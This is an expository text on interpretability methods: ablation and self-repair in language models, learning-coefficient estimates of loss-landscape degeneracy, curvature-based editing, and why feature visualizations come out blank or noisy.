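Models can learn backups without dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of the network. Wang and colleagues had suggested that dropout was the cause, but McGrath and colleagues found backups in a model trained without it. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) reports that backup heads also copy names in more varied text, even when nothing has been removed. A researcher who tested them only on the original kind of sentence would therefore also have a dataset gap.

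### Self-repair of single heads

Rushing and Nanda removed individual attention heads in several models, using ordinary text rather than one narrow task. They define self-repair as the change in the correct word's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. For example, if a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

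Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the network overcompensated, and removing a helpful head improved the prediction. The repair was incomplete on average, and a few heads matter far more than the rest, so removing heads can still help researchers find the most important ones. It is more likely to miss borderline heads.

Part of the repair comes from normalization, which divides the residual stream by a scale S that depends on its length. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, so the new scale S′ is smaller and everything that remains gets amplified. If nothing else reacts, the logit changes by

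(S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

Suppose the correct word's logit is 15 and the head's direct effect of 0.5 is removed. If S/S′ = 1.02, the logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half the loss, even though no other component's output has changed. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat this figure as a rough indication.

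Another part comes from neurons that had been cancelling some of the head's output. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons often accounted for much of this effect. In Llama 7B, the most active of them offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons differ between prompts, so researchers can't switch off a fixed set of them.

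This kind of cancellation is common when models run normally. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer partly reverses what the previous one added to the residual stream. The average cosine between neighbouring layers' contributions was about −0.2, close to what Dam and Gopalakrishnan measured in Qwen2.5-0.5B. When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. Removing a contribution would therefore also remove its correction, so the total effect would look small.

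Self-repair may thus be partly a side effect of how these models normally work. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-2 has backup heads even though it doesn't show the pattern between neighbouring layers.

### The choice of replacement value

To remove a component, researchers can replace its output with zero, its average, or its value on another input (called resampling). Wang and colleagues used averages to preserve any constant that later layers rely on. They averaged over similar sentences with three unrelated names, so the replacement kept the grammar but not the information about which name to repeat.

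Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, compared the choices by replacing half of all attention neurons at random. Here a neuron is one number in an attention head's output. The table shows how often the models predicted the next token correctly:

| Replacement | OPT 1.3B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 60% |
| Average | 42% | 50% |
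| Zero | 42% | 48% |
| Value from random text | 26% to 30% | 18% to 27% |

In every row below the first, the network loses the information from half of these neurons. The much larger loss with resampling must therefore come mostly from the replacement values, which carry misleading information from unrelated text. So a component can look unimportant when replaced by its average but important when replaced by a random value. If even resampling has no effect, that is stronger evidence that the component doesn't matter, at least when it has no backup.

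Resampling disturbs normalization less, however. For one head in Pythia 160M, Rushing and Nanda looked at the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The normalization scale shrank on 91% of these tokens when the head's output was resampled, 99% when it was replaced with its average and 100% when it was set to zero. For another head, setting the output to zero sometimes raised the correct word's logit even though the head had been helping. Researchers can avoid this by holding the normalization scale fixed, but doing so can hide a different kind of component.

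### Neurons that act through normalization

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied neurons in the final layer that seem to do almost nothing. The model's last step multiplies the residual stream by the unembedding, a matrix that turns it into one logit per token. Researchers often multiply a neuron's output vector by this matrix to see which tokens the neuron favours. For these neurons, called entropy neurons, the result is nearly the same for every token. But their output vectors are unusually long. Training penalizes large weights, so these vectors would probably have shrunk if they were useless.

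In GPT-2 small, the residual stream has 768 dimensions, and the unembedding maps about a dozen directions in it to almost zero. Entropy neurons write almost entirely to these directions. This increases the norm of the residual stream, so the final normalization shrinks everything else.

Suppose the residual stream has length 6 and gives two tokens logits of 4 and 0, so the first has a probability of 98%. A neuron then adds a vector of length 8 in an ignored direction, at right angles to the existing stream. The total length becomes √(6² + 8²) = 10, and normalization multiplies the logits by 6/10, which makes them 2.4 and 0. The first token is still the more likely one, but its probability falls to 92%.

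To test this explanation, the researchers replaced each neuron's activation with its average, once letting the normalization scale change and once holding it fixed. Fixing the scale made no significant difference to the effect on the model's loss for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but made the effect much smaller for six entropy neurons. Holding the scale fixed, which helps with self-repair of attention heads, therefore produces a false negative for entropy neurons. GIM also holds the scale fixed in its backward pass, so it would probably miss them as well.

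Stolfo and colleagues also gave GPT-2 short passages of repeated text, which make the model very confident about the next token. During the repetition, they kept one entropy neuron's activation from rising above its average from when the text first appeared. The entropy of the predictions, a measure of their uncertainty, fell by up to 70%. Normally this neuron limits the model's confidence, which slightly increases the loss when the prediction is right and prevents a large loss when it is wrong.

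Some output measures would miss this. Accuracy hardly changes, because the model's top-ranked token usually stays the same. The average change in loss can also be close to zero, since increases on some tokens offset decreases on others. The researchers avoided this by averaging the absolute change on each token. Before concluding that a component has no effect, a researcher should also check the model's entropy or the absolute change in loss.

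### Removing several components at once

If removing a component changes nothing, the component may be idle on these inputs, or the network may contain something that can replace it. Removing two components together can distinguish these cases. Their interaction is

effect of removing both − effect of removing A − effect of removing B

In the attention example, removing either score alone changes the output by 0 and removing both changes it by −1, so the interaction is −1. The individual removals would suggest that neither score matters. Edin and colleagues compare this to a firing squad in which two soldiers each fire a fatal shot, so each can say that the prisoner would have died anyway.

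Testing every combination is rarely possible. GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads form 10,296 pairs, and some functions may have more than one backup. McGrath and colleagues' before-and-after comparison can narrow the search. A researcher removes one component, looks for later components whose direct effect on the answer increases, and then removes those too. For attention scores, the best candidates to remove together are tokens with large weights and similar value vectors.

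A large joint effect can have causes other than redundancy. Wang and colleagues could remove any single feed-forward layer except the first from GPT-2 small, and the model still completed the sentences well. When they removed the other eleven together, it failed completely. The layers may compensate for one another, but removing eleven also leaves the rest of the network with activations unlike those in training. Replacing a random half of the attention neurons lowers accuracy too, even when the replacements are average values.

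A useful control is to remove the component together with a random one from the suspected backup's layer, using the same kind of replacement. If the suspected backup produces a much larger interaction than random partners, the two components probably do overlapping work. If no partner produces a large interaction, the component is more likely to be idle on these inputs, although redundancy among three or more components could still mask its effect.

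## What do flat directions in the loss say about a network's structure?

Researchers can also take the gradient of the loss, the network's average error on a dataset, with respect to its weights. At a minimum of the loss, this gradient is zero for every weight, including the most important ones, so it can't show which weights the network uses. A flat direction, which is a change to one or more weights that leaves the loss the same, is more informative.

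### Free weights in a two-unit network

Suppose a small network computes

f(x) = v₁·ReLU(w₁x) + v₂·ReLU(w₂x)

and has learned to output 3x on the inputs x = 1 and x = 2.

If w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1, the second unit outputs 0 on both inputs, so the network fits the data perfectly with v₁ = 3 and any value of v₂. But v₂ does affect the output on negative inputs. At x = −2, the second unit outputs 2 and the network outputs 2v₂.

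If w₁ and w₂ are both 1, the output on the data is (v₁ + v₂)x. The network fits the data whenever v₁ + v₂ = 3, for example with v₁ = 1 and v₂ = 2, or with 5 and −2. Raising v₁ and lowering v₂ by the same amount is therefore a flat direction, and it stays flat on every input because the two units have the same incoming weight. With v₁ = 1 and v₂ = 2, ablating either unit changes the output, so both look necessary, although one unit with an outgoing weight of 3 could replace them.

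With squared error, the loss in the second case is 2.5(v₁ + v₂ − 3)². Its second derivative with respect to each weight is 5, so neither weight looks free to vary. The flat direction appears only in the Hessian, the matrix that also contains the mixed second derivatives. The Hessian's eigenvalues, the curvatures along its main directions, are 10 and 0.

Some changes to the weights and biases don't affect the output of any ReLU network, whatever it has learned. One example is doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights.

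### When zero curvature is misleading

The losses a² + b² and a²b² both have a minimum at a = b = 0. The first has a second derivative of 2 in every direction there. The second has a Hessian of all zeros, just like a loss that doesn't depend on a or b at all. Starting from that minimum, a²b² stays at 0 if only one weight changes, but rises to 1 if both change to 1. It is zero only along the a and b axes.

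Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory handles such cases by measuring how much room the weights have. Let V(ε) be the volume of weight settings near the minimum whose loss is less than ε above it. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly as

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

The exponent λ is the *learning coefficient*. A smaller λ means that more room remains as the tolerance gets tighter. The next table gives the areas for a and b between −1 and 1:

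| Tolerance ε | Area where a² + b² < ε | Area where a²b² < ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.031 | 1.32 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00031 | 0.22 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0000031 | 0.032 |

Each row divides ε by 100. The first area also falls by a factor of 100, so λ = 1. The second falls by a factor of 6 and then 7, and this factor slowly approaches 10, the square root of 100, so λ = ½. (The approach is slow because the area also contains a logarithm of ε.)

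If the loss rises quadratically along some directions and is completely flat along the others, λ is half the number of quadratic directions. Twice λ therefore serves as an effective parameter count, which is 2 for a² + b² and 1 for a²b². The outgoing weights of the two identical units together count as one effective parameter.

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) shows how a²b² can arise from a component and its backup. Suppose the output is a + b − ab, with both weights at 1. Setting either weight to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero lowers it to 0. If u and v are the changes in a and b from 1, the squared error is exactly u²v². λ is therefore ½ both for a component with a backup and for two units that share the work, so λ can't be used to distinguish these kinds of redundancy.

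The coefficient λ doesn't measure importance either. If the output is sθ and the correct value of θ is 1, then λ = ½ for any nonzero s, but setting θ to zero changes the output by s, which can be tiny or enormous.

### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can compute these volumes directly for a network with millions of weights. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, estimate λ around one trained network by letting its weights wander at random and recording how much the loss rises. The sampler repeatedly takes a small step that lowers the loss on a batch of data, adds random noise, and pulls the weights back towards their trained values w*. If n is the number of training examples, the estimate is

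λ̂ = (n / log n) × (average loss during the walk − loss at w*)

With a million examples, the factor is about 72,000. If the loss is 0.01 higher on average, λ̂ is about 720, which corresponds to about 1,440 effective parameters.

The weights can move along a flat direction without raising the loss, so that direction adds nothing to the estimate. Each curved direction adds ½, however steep it is, because the weights stay closer to w* along steeper directions and the average rise in loss is the same. This holds as long as the pull towards w* is weak compared with the curvature.

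Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on networks without activation functions, whose true coefficient is known, and found it accurate up to 100 million parameters. The true coefficient isn't known for ordinary networks, so the researchers recommend comparing estimates between similar models. For example, when they trained the image classifier ResNet-18 with higher learning rates or smaller batches, the estimates were lower and test accuracy was higher.

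The sampler's settings also affect the result. A stronger pull makes more of the weakly curved directions look flat. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) reports that the estimate for the same model changed steadily with the logarithm of the pull's strength. If the steps are too small, the weights barely move, and the estimate is close to zero even if the loss is steep in every direction, so this failure can be mistaken for a perfectly flat network. Ji and colleagues found the opposite problem in a language model with a billion parameters. The usual sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size, which changed the model's predictions, so the estimate no longer described the loss near the trained weights.

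Such failures can be hard to notice. *From Global to Local* (2025) warns that the standard sampler might give plausible but wrong values. A version that adapts its step size to each weight fails visibly when the steps are too large. A common check, described in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), is to try many step sizes and look for a range over which the estimate stays constant. At the smallest step sizes, the estimate could stay constant only because the sampler isn't moving the weights, so the researcher should also check that they have moved.

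### Degeneracies that hide structure

Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that free weights make networks harder to interpret, because the weights a researcher sees are partly arbitrary. They identify three sources of such freedom, or degeneracy:

- **Dependent activations.** Some weighted sum of a layer's activations is zero on every input in the data. Both cases in the two-unit network are of this kind, since a silent unit's activation is zero by itself and identical units differ by zero. Each such dependence frees as many weights as the next layer has units.
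- **Dependent gradients.** The rest of the network ignores some combination of a layer's values. For example, if later layers use only the sum of two units' inputs, a weight change that raises one and lowers the other equally has no effect.
- **Synchronized units.** Two ReLU units switch on for exactly the same inputs. They then act together like a linear layer, and a researcher can mix their incoming weights and undo the mixing in their outgoing weights.

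These dependencies may hold only on the training data. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, pushes free weights towards zero. In the two-unit network, v₂ would shrink, so the silent unit would do little even on negative inputs.

In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) built and tested a method that removes the first two kinds of degeneracy. It first finds the directions along which a layer's activations vary and drops those with almost no variation. It then uses gradients to drop the directions that do not affect the next layer, and chooses the remaining ones so that each should interact with few directions in that layer. They compared it with principal component analysis (PCA), which does only the first step.

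The method worked fairly well on small networks. In five transformers trained to add numbers modulo 113, the middle layers had about 3 irrelevant directions in total, compared with 14 for PCA. In small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, the new directions always had fewer important interactions. One direction in each layer also separated animals from vehicles, a distinction that PCA spread over several. Setting this direction to the average for the correct group raised accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%, which supports that interpretation.

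On GPT-2 small, the first four directions tracked a token's position in the text, but most of the others were no easier to interpret than those from PCA. The researchers conclude that the current method isn't suitable for large language models. One possible reason is that it assumes a layer has no more features than dimensions, while language models seem to fit in many more by letting them overlap. So removing these two kinds of free directions isn't enough to make a language model understandable. The result doesn't show whether removing synchronized units would help, because the method doesn't remove them.

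### Attention heads and stages of training

Researchers can also estimate the coefficient for a single component by varying only that component's weights. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues did this for each attention head in a small two-layer transformer throughout training (*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, 2024). The coefficients of heads with the same function changed in similar ways during training. A low coefficient doesn't mean that a head does little. In the second layer, heads that follow a simple rule, such as continuing a repeated sequence, had lower coefficients than heads that memorize many common word combinations.

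The coefficients also depend on the dataset. Two heads that continue repeated sequences had almost equal coefficients on general text, but one had a clearly higher coefficient on code. When the researchers removed this head, many of the worst-affected predictions involved punctuation and special characters.

The coefficient of a whole model can also mark stages of training. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) divides the training of small transformers at the points where the trend in the estimated coefficient changes. Most of these stages coincided with visible changes in the model's internal structure and behavior.

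Ji and colleagues tested whether this geometry agrees with ablation in Pythia-1B, on a task that requires closing nested brackets. They measured all 144 attention heads and feed-forward blocks. Their sampler, unlike the usual one, allowed only changes that left the model's predictions nearly intact. At the end of training, the rank correlation between a component's coefficient and the effect of removing it was 0.64 on the bracket task. It was only 0.16 on ordinary text containing brackets.

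They also compared 154 checkpoints from the model's training. When a component's total curvature changed between neighbouring checkpoints, its ablation effect tended to change in the same direction (median correlation 0.51). Part of this correlation comes from a trend across the whole model, because it was still 0.26 when they paired each component's curvature with the ablation effect of another component chosen at random.

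The eight heads in the first layer can partly replace one another. The sum of their individual curvatures correlated with the sum of their individual ablation effects (0.71) but not with the effect of ablating all eight together (0.03). Measuring curvature one component at a time therefore misses redundancy, just as ablating one component at a time does.

The loss was almost exactly quadratic within the region the researchers allowed, and higher-order terms typically changed the estimate by about 0.03%. The a²b² problem therefore had little effect inside single components, though this measurement couldn't detect it between two components. Curvatures ranged continuously from large to tiny, with no gap between steep and flat directions, so the number of flat directions in this model depends on the cutoff the researcher chooses.

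### Directions that are flat only on average

A direction can look nearly flat because only a few inputs depend on it. Suppose a model has memorized 1,000 texts, each using its own direction, with curvature 50 on that text and 0 on the rest. Each of these directions has an average curvature of 0.05, so a direction with curvature 1 on every text looks twenty times as important.

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, found this pattern in the language model OLMo-2 7B. They estimated average curvature from about 20 million tokens, then removed the directions with the lowest curvature from the feed-forward blocks of three layers. The table shows how much of its original performance the model kept:

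| Task | Performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95% to 106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93% to 99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74% to 86% |
| Mathematics | 66% to 74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3% to 16% |

On one math word problem, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as before the edit but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Among factual questions, performance fell most on those about rarely mentioned relations, such as who runs a company.

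The researchers kept the steepest directions, which together made up 60% of the total curvature in the edited weights. The removed directions held the other 40%, so they were not all close to flat. Even so, the experiment is strong evidence against treating directions with low average curvature as unused. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) accounts for this with a method that looks for weight directions a researcher can remove on some inputs but not on others.

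### Stalled or converged?

A flat loss is also no evidence that training has succeeded. If both incoming weights in the two-unit network are −1, both units output 0 on the inputs 1 and 2. The network then outputs 0 instead of 3 and 6, for a loss of 22.5. Every gradient is zero, so training is stuck even though the network has learned nothing. Small weight changes have no effect, so the learning coefficient is 0, the lowest possible value.

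Estimates of the coefficient also depend on the weights being at a minimum, and during training they often aren't. Suppose the loss is ½(w − 0.2)² and the sampler starts at w = 0, where the loss is 0.02. If the factor in front of the estimate is 100 and the pull toward the starting point is weak, the weight moves around near 0.2 and the average loss is 0.005. The estimate is then 100 × (0.005 − 0.02) = −1.5, although a true coefficient can't be negative. A less extreme case could give a small positive number that looks like a flat direction. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that they have no clear way to confirm that the weights are at a minimum, and they trust the ranking of their estimates more than the values.

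Bushnaq and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the changed network's outputs with the original network's outputs instead of the correct answers, which makes the original weights an exact minimum by definition. Ji and colleagues do the same with the model's predicted probabilities. This comparison shows which weight changes preserve the network's behavior, but not whether training had finished. Checking that requires the ordinary loss, which a researcher can compare with the loss of a copy trained further or from a new random start.

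## Why do some feature visualizations come out blank or as noise?

Feature visualization uses gradients to change an image's pixels, just as training uses them to change a network's weights. If the gradient is zero for the starting image, the pixels never change, even if the unit works normally. If it isn't zero, the result is often noise.

### Gradient ascent on an image

Erhan, Bengio and others introduced the method in 2009 under the name activation maximization. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, describe it as a search for the image x with the highest activation a(x). The search starts from random noise and repeats the step

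x ← x + ε · ∂a/∂x

where ε sets the size of the step.

Suppose an image has only two pixels, with values between 0 and 1, and the unit computes ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1). The best image is (1, 0), with an activation of 3. A search that starts at (0.5, 0.5) has a gradient of (2, −3) and reaches the best image. If it starts at (0.2, 0.8) instead, the input to the ReLU is −1, so the gradient is zero and the image doesn't change.

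Researchers usually optimize an image to maximize a unit's activation minus a penalty for looking unnatural. If the unit contributes no gradient, only the penalty changes the pixels. A penalty on values far from mid-grey then fades the starting noise to plain grey. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) visualizes sparse autoencoder features with a penalty that favours dark backgrounds, so a missing gradient would probably leave a black image. The paper excludes dead features before visualizing the rest.

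A visualization of a single unit is more likely to come out blank than one of a whole channel, which consists of all the units that apply the same filter at different positions in the image. For a channel, one active position is enough to start the search. If a channel has 196 positions and each has a 90% chance of being inactive on random noise, the chance that all are inactive is about one in a billion, assuming the positions are independent.

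### Restoring a missing gradient

The simplest fix is to maximize the total entering the ReLU instead of the ReLU's output. In the two-pixel example, the total has a gradient of (2, −3) everywhere, so the search succeeds from any starting image. *Visualization Regularizers for Neural Network based Image Recognition* (2016) justifies this on the grounds that the activation function never falls as its input rises, so an image that maximizes the total also maximizes the activation. The tutorial for Lucid, a widely used visualization library, also targets values before the ReLU.

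GELU and Swish decrease over part of their input range, which causes a different problem. When a unit's total input is −2, GELU has a slope of −0.085, so gradient ascent on the output lowers the total input and moves the unit further from firing. Maximizing the total input instead of the output also avoids this problem.

But this repair only bypasses the target unit's own activation function. Inactive ReLU units in earlier layers can still block the gradient on its way to the pixels. For this case, Lucid has a redirected gradient, which visual, a library for the PyTorch framework, reimplements. Let zᵢ be the total that enters ReLU i in some layer, and gᵢ the slope of the objective with respect to that ReLU's output. For each image, the backward pass through the layer works as follows:

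1. Compute the ordinary gradient, which equals gᵢ where zᵢ is positive and 0 where zᵢ is negative.
2. If any entry of this gradient is nonzero, use it unchanged.
3. If every entry is zero, use gᵢ wherever it is positive and 0 wherever it is negative.

For example, if the totals are −1, −2 and −0.5 and the slopes are 2, −1 and 0.5, the ordinary gradient is (0, 0, 0) and the redirected one is (2, 0, 0.5). The rule ignores the negative slope because an inactive unit's output cannot go any lower. If the first total were 0.1 instead of −1, the ordinary gradient would be (2, 0, 0) and the rule would not change it, even though raising the third unit would also help. In visual, the rule applies only during the first 16 steps, after which the ordinary gradient is used.

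Both repairs can also produce a picture for a unit that can't fire. Suppose no input can bring a unit's total above −10. Maximizing the total might raise it from −60 to −10 and produce a detailed image, but the unit would still output 0. A researcher who uses these repairs should therefore run the finished image through the unmodified network and check the unit's output. A positive output shows that the unit can fire, although it may still output 0 on every photograph.

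### Toy problems with a known answer

Nobody knows the best image for a unit deep inside a real network, so it is hard to tell how far a search has fallen short. Linse, Barth and Martinetz (2024), in *Leaky ReLUs That Differ in Forward and Backward Pass Facilitate Activation Maximization*, therefore constructed functions whose best image is known to be completely white. Pixels range from −1 (black) to 1 (white), and each function adds up one term per pixel. In the table, leaky ReLUs multiply negative values by 0.1:

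| Term for each pixel x | Slope if the pixel starts light | Slope if it starts dark | What happens to dark pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) | 1 | 0 | They never change |
| Leaky(x) | 1 | 0.1 | They brighten ten times more slowly |
| Leaky(x) + Leaky(−0.2x) | 0.98 | −0.1 | They turn black |

The search fails on the first function because of zero slopes, which Linse and colleagues call sparse gradients. On the second, the search would eventually succeed, but a researcher who stops early sees a mixture of white and dark pixels. The search takes longer in deeper networks, because two inactive leaky units in a row have a combined slope of only 0.01.

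The third function has a local maximum. A black pixel contributes 0.1 and a white one 0.98, but a pixel that starts dark would have to pass through 0 on the way to white, so gradient ascent leaves it black no matter how many steps it runs. The resulting pattern of black and white reflects the random starting image and nothing about the function.

All three problems become milder as the leak approaches 1, because the network becomes closer to a linear one, which has no misleading local maxima. But changing the leak of a trained network also changes its predictions. Linse and colleagues therefore keep the original ReLUs for computing the activation and use a leak only for computing the gradient, a method they call ProxyGrad. In the third toy problem, a leak of 0.3 in the gradient would change the slope of dark pixels from −0.1 to 0.1, so they would turn white.

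They tested this on the class outputs of a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, starting from noise on a grey background. The table shows the approximate average activation in the original network:

| Steps | Blur and small rotations at each step | Ordinary gradient | ProxyGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 40 | 50 |
| 10 | Yes | 30 | 40 |
| 500 | No | 300 | 330 |
| 500 | Yes | 100 | 130 |

Using leaky ReLUs in both the forward and backward passes tended to give lower activations than the ordinary gradient, so the gain comes from changing the backward pass alone. The improvement after 500 steps is modest, at 10% without blurring and 30% with it. The ordinary gradient worked well enough that completely blank images can't be the usual outcome for class outputs, though they may be more common for single units in inner layers.

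The repair can also add content to the picture. With a leak of 0.3, far above the best setting, the picture for the class "poncho" filled with something like animal faces. The researchers suspect that a part of the network that processes faces dominates the altered gradient. A visualization can therefore show a recognizable object that the chosen unit doesn't respond to.

### Where the static comes from

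After 500 steps, the activation was about 100 when the image was blurred and rotated, compared with about 300 when it wasn't. Much of the unblurred image's effect on the network therefore seems to depend on fine patterns that these changes destroy.

*Feature Visualization* traces part of the noise to strided convolutions, which move their filter more than one pixel at a time, and to pooling, which merges neighbouring values into one. If a filter three pixels wide moves along a row in steps of two, it covers every second pixel twice and the pixels between them once. With all weights equal to 1, the gradient along the row is 1, 2, 1, 2 and so on, even though the filter itself has no stripes. In two dimensions this becomes a checkerboard, and each further strided layer adds a coarser one. Gradient ascent adds these patterns to the image at every step.

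According to the article, this is an important part of the explanation but not all of it, since the static also resembles adversarial examples. In both cases, a pattern that rarely occurs in photographs strongly affects the network.

Researchers suppress the static in several ways:

- **Penalizing fine detail.** A common penalty, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of 100 pixels that alternates between 0 and 1 has a total variation of 99, while a row with a single edge has 1. The penalty also weakens real edges and fine textures.
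- **Moving the image.** Shifting, rotating or rescaling the image slightly before each step favours patterns that still work afterwards. A checkerboard that has to line up with the filter positions usually doesn't.
- **Using a model of real images.** Nguyen and colleagues searched among the images that a generator network can produce. The results look the most natural, but it may be unclear what comes from the unit and what from the generator.

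A fourth approach, preconditioning, changes the steps the search takes. It describes the image as a sum of waves, from coarse to fine, and rescales them so that fine waves no longer change the fastest. The best images stay the same, but the search can reach a different local maximum. *Feature Visualization* combines preconditioning with image shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and rescaling by up to 5%. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues against such hand-made constraints because they can introduce a bias from outside the network.

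### The optimizer or the architecture?

Static comes partly from the architecture, whose stride determines which fine patterns the gradient contains, and partly from the optimizer, which determines how many of them end up in the image. Preconditioning reduces the static without changing the network, so the amount of static in an image is weak evidence of how much the network relies on fine detail in photographs. But if the finished image activates the unit strongly, the unit's sensitivity to that static is a property of the network.

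Repeated fragments are harder to explain. An image that maximizes the class "bell pepper" may contain many pieces of shiny green skin but no complete pepper. Nguyen and colleagues consider two explanations. The network may have learned only the local features that distinguish peppers from other classes, or the search may produce fragments because adding another one is easier than arranging a whole object. When the target is a channel, the objective can also reward repetition, since it averages the activation over all positions and each additional copy raises the average.

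A researcher can start to separate these explanations by holding the network fixed and varying the starting image, the constraints and the gradient rule. If a pattern appears under only some of these settings, it probably depends on the search. A pattern that appears under all of them could still come from a bias that the searches share, so the better test of an architectural cause is to change the architecture, retrain the network and repeat the same visualization.

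### Grey filters that revealed a design fault

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, made such a change. They examined the first two layers of AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012. Some of its first-layer features were dead, and the survey *How convolutional neural network see the world* (2018) describes these as plain grey squares. The others mostly responded to very fine or very coarse detail, with little in between.

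AlexNet's second layer showed aliasing, which happens when a filter samples a pattern in steps too large to capture its detail. The network's first filters were 11 pixels wide and moved four pixels at a time. At that stride, stripes that repeat every 5 pixels produce the same sequence of responses as stripes that repeat every 20, so later layers can't distinguish them from those responses.

Zeiler and Fergus reduced the filters to 7 by 7 pixels and the stride to 2. The new network had fewer dead features in the first layer and no visible aliasing in the second. Its top five guesses missed the correct class for 16.5% of images, down from 18.1% in their replication of AlexNet.

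The researchers produced these grey squares without a search, so a failed search can't explain them. First-layer filters act directly on the pixels, so their weights can be displayed as small images. For higher layers, Zeiler and Fergus used a "deconvnet", which starts from a unit's activation on a real photograph and traces it back through the layers to the pixels. The method therefore can't show anything for a unit that doesn't activate on any of the photographs.

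The lower error rate doesn't show how much the dead filters mattered, because the researchers changed filter size and stride together, and the new design also removed the aliasing. Stride may not be the only cause of poor first-layer filters. In the researchers' own network, a few filters at first dominated the rest, and they had to limit the size of the filters' weights during training to prevent this.

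### Visualizations and photographs take different paths

A clear visualization can also be misleading. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) tested whether visualizations activate the same units as the photographs they are supposed to explain. It used the class outputs of the image classifier Inception-V1 because the correct answer is known for them. For example, a good visualization for the "cat" output should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats.

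For each layer, they calculated the rank correlation between the activations for pairs of images and put the results on a common scale:

similarity = (S_vis − S_diff) / (S_same − S_diff)

S_vis is the correlation between visualizations and photographs of the same class, S_same is the correlation between photographs of the same class, and S_diff is the correlation between photographs of different classes. If these are 0.32, 0.50 and 0.30, the similarity is 0.1.

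Throughout the first two thirds of the layers, the similarity was about 0, meaning that the picture for "cat" had no more in common with photographs of cats than photographs of airplanes do. The similarity rose only in the last third. Some difference in the early layers is harmless, since a picture can have unnatural colors and still show the right object. But the mismatch extended to middle layers that, according to *Feature Visualization*, detect parts of objects.

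This is good evidence that these pictures don't show how the network processes photographs, at least for one method and the class outputs of one network. The pictures may still accurately show what can activate the unit. Geirhos and colleagues also show that units that are inactive on natural images can dominate a visualization.

They then asked what a perfect visualization could guarantee. Suppose someone knows which images give a unit its highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are. If they guess the midpoint of those two values for every other image, they will never be wrong by more than half the range. The researchers proved that no method can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general, or even for functions that only rise as their inputs rise.

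For instance, let x be the brightness of an image, from 0 to 1. The functions x and x¹⁰⁰ both have their minimum of 0 at x = 0 and their maximum of 1 at x = 1, so they have the same visualizations, but at x = 0.9 the first is 0.9 and the second is about 0.00003. Even for a plain weighted sum of pixels, the image that maximizes the sum shows only the sign of each weight, not its size.

These are worst cases. Real units may behave more regularly, in which case a visualization can be useful even without a guarantee that it is reliable. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend using visualizations to form hypotheses but not to confirm them, and advise researchers to look at real images as well.

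### Matching real activations instead of maximizing

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) changes the generated image until the values in each channel have the same distribution as in about 50 reference images, instead of maximizing the activation. The references can be, for example, photographs of a class or image patches that strongly activate an inner unit. Suppose a channel has values of 5, 1 and 9 at three positions, and the references typically have 2, 3 and 4. VITAL matches the values by rank, so the targets are 3, 2 and 4. This discourages images full of repeated fragments, which would produce too many high values.

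For inner units, VITAL also weights each value by how much it contributed to the unit's activation. Without this weighting, the picture for an ear detector might include grass because many animals in the reference images stand on it.

The table compares VITAL with the preconditioned search from *Feature Visualization*. The first two result columns show how often the visualized network assigned the picture to the intended class. The remaining columns show how often CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, did so.

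| Visualized network | Same network, older search | Same network, VITAL | CLIP, older search | CLIP, VITAL | CLIP, real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 21% | 99.9% | 7% | 67% | 69% |
| ConvNeXt | 60% | 99.97% | 3% | 64% | 66% |
| ViT-L-16 (vision transformer) | 25% | 99.8% | 2% | 68% | 65% |
| ViT-L-32 (vision transformer) | 17% | 90% | 10% | 56% | 66% |

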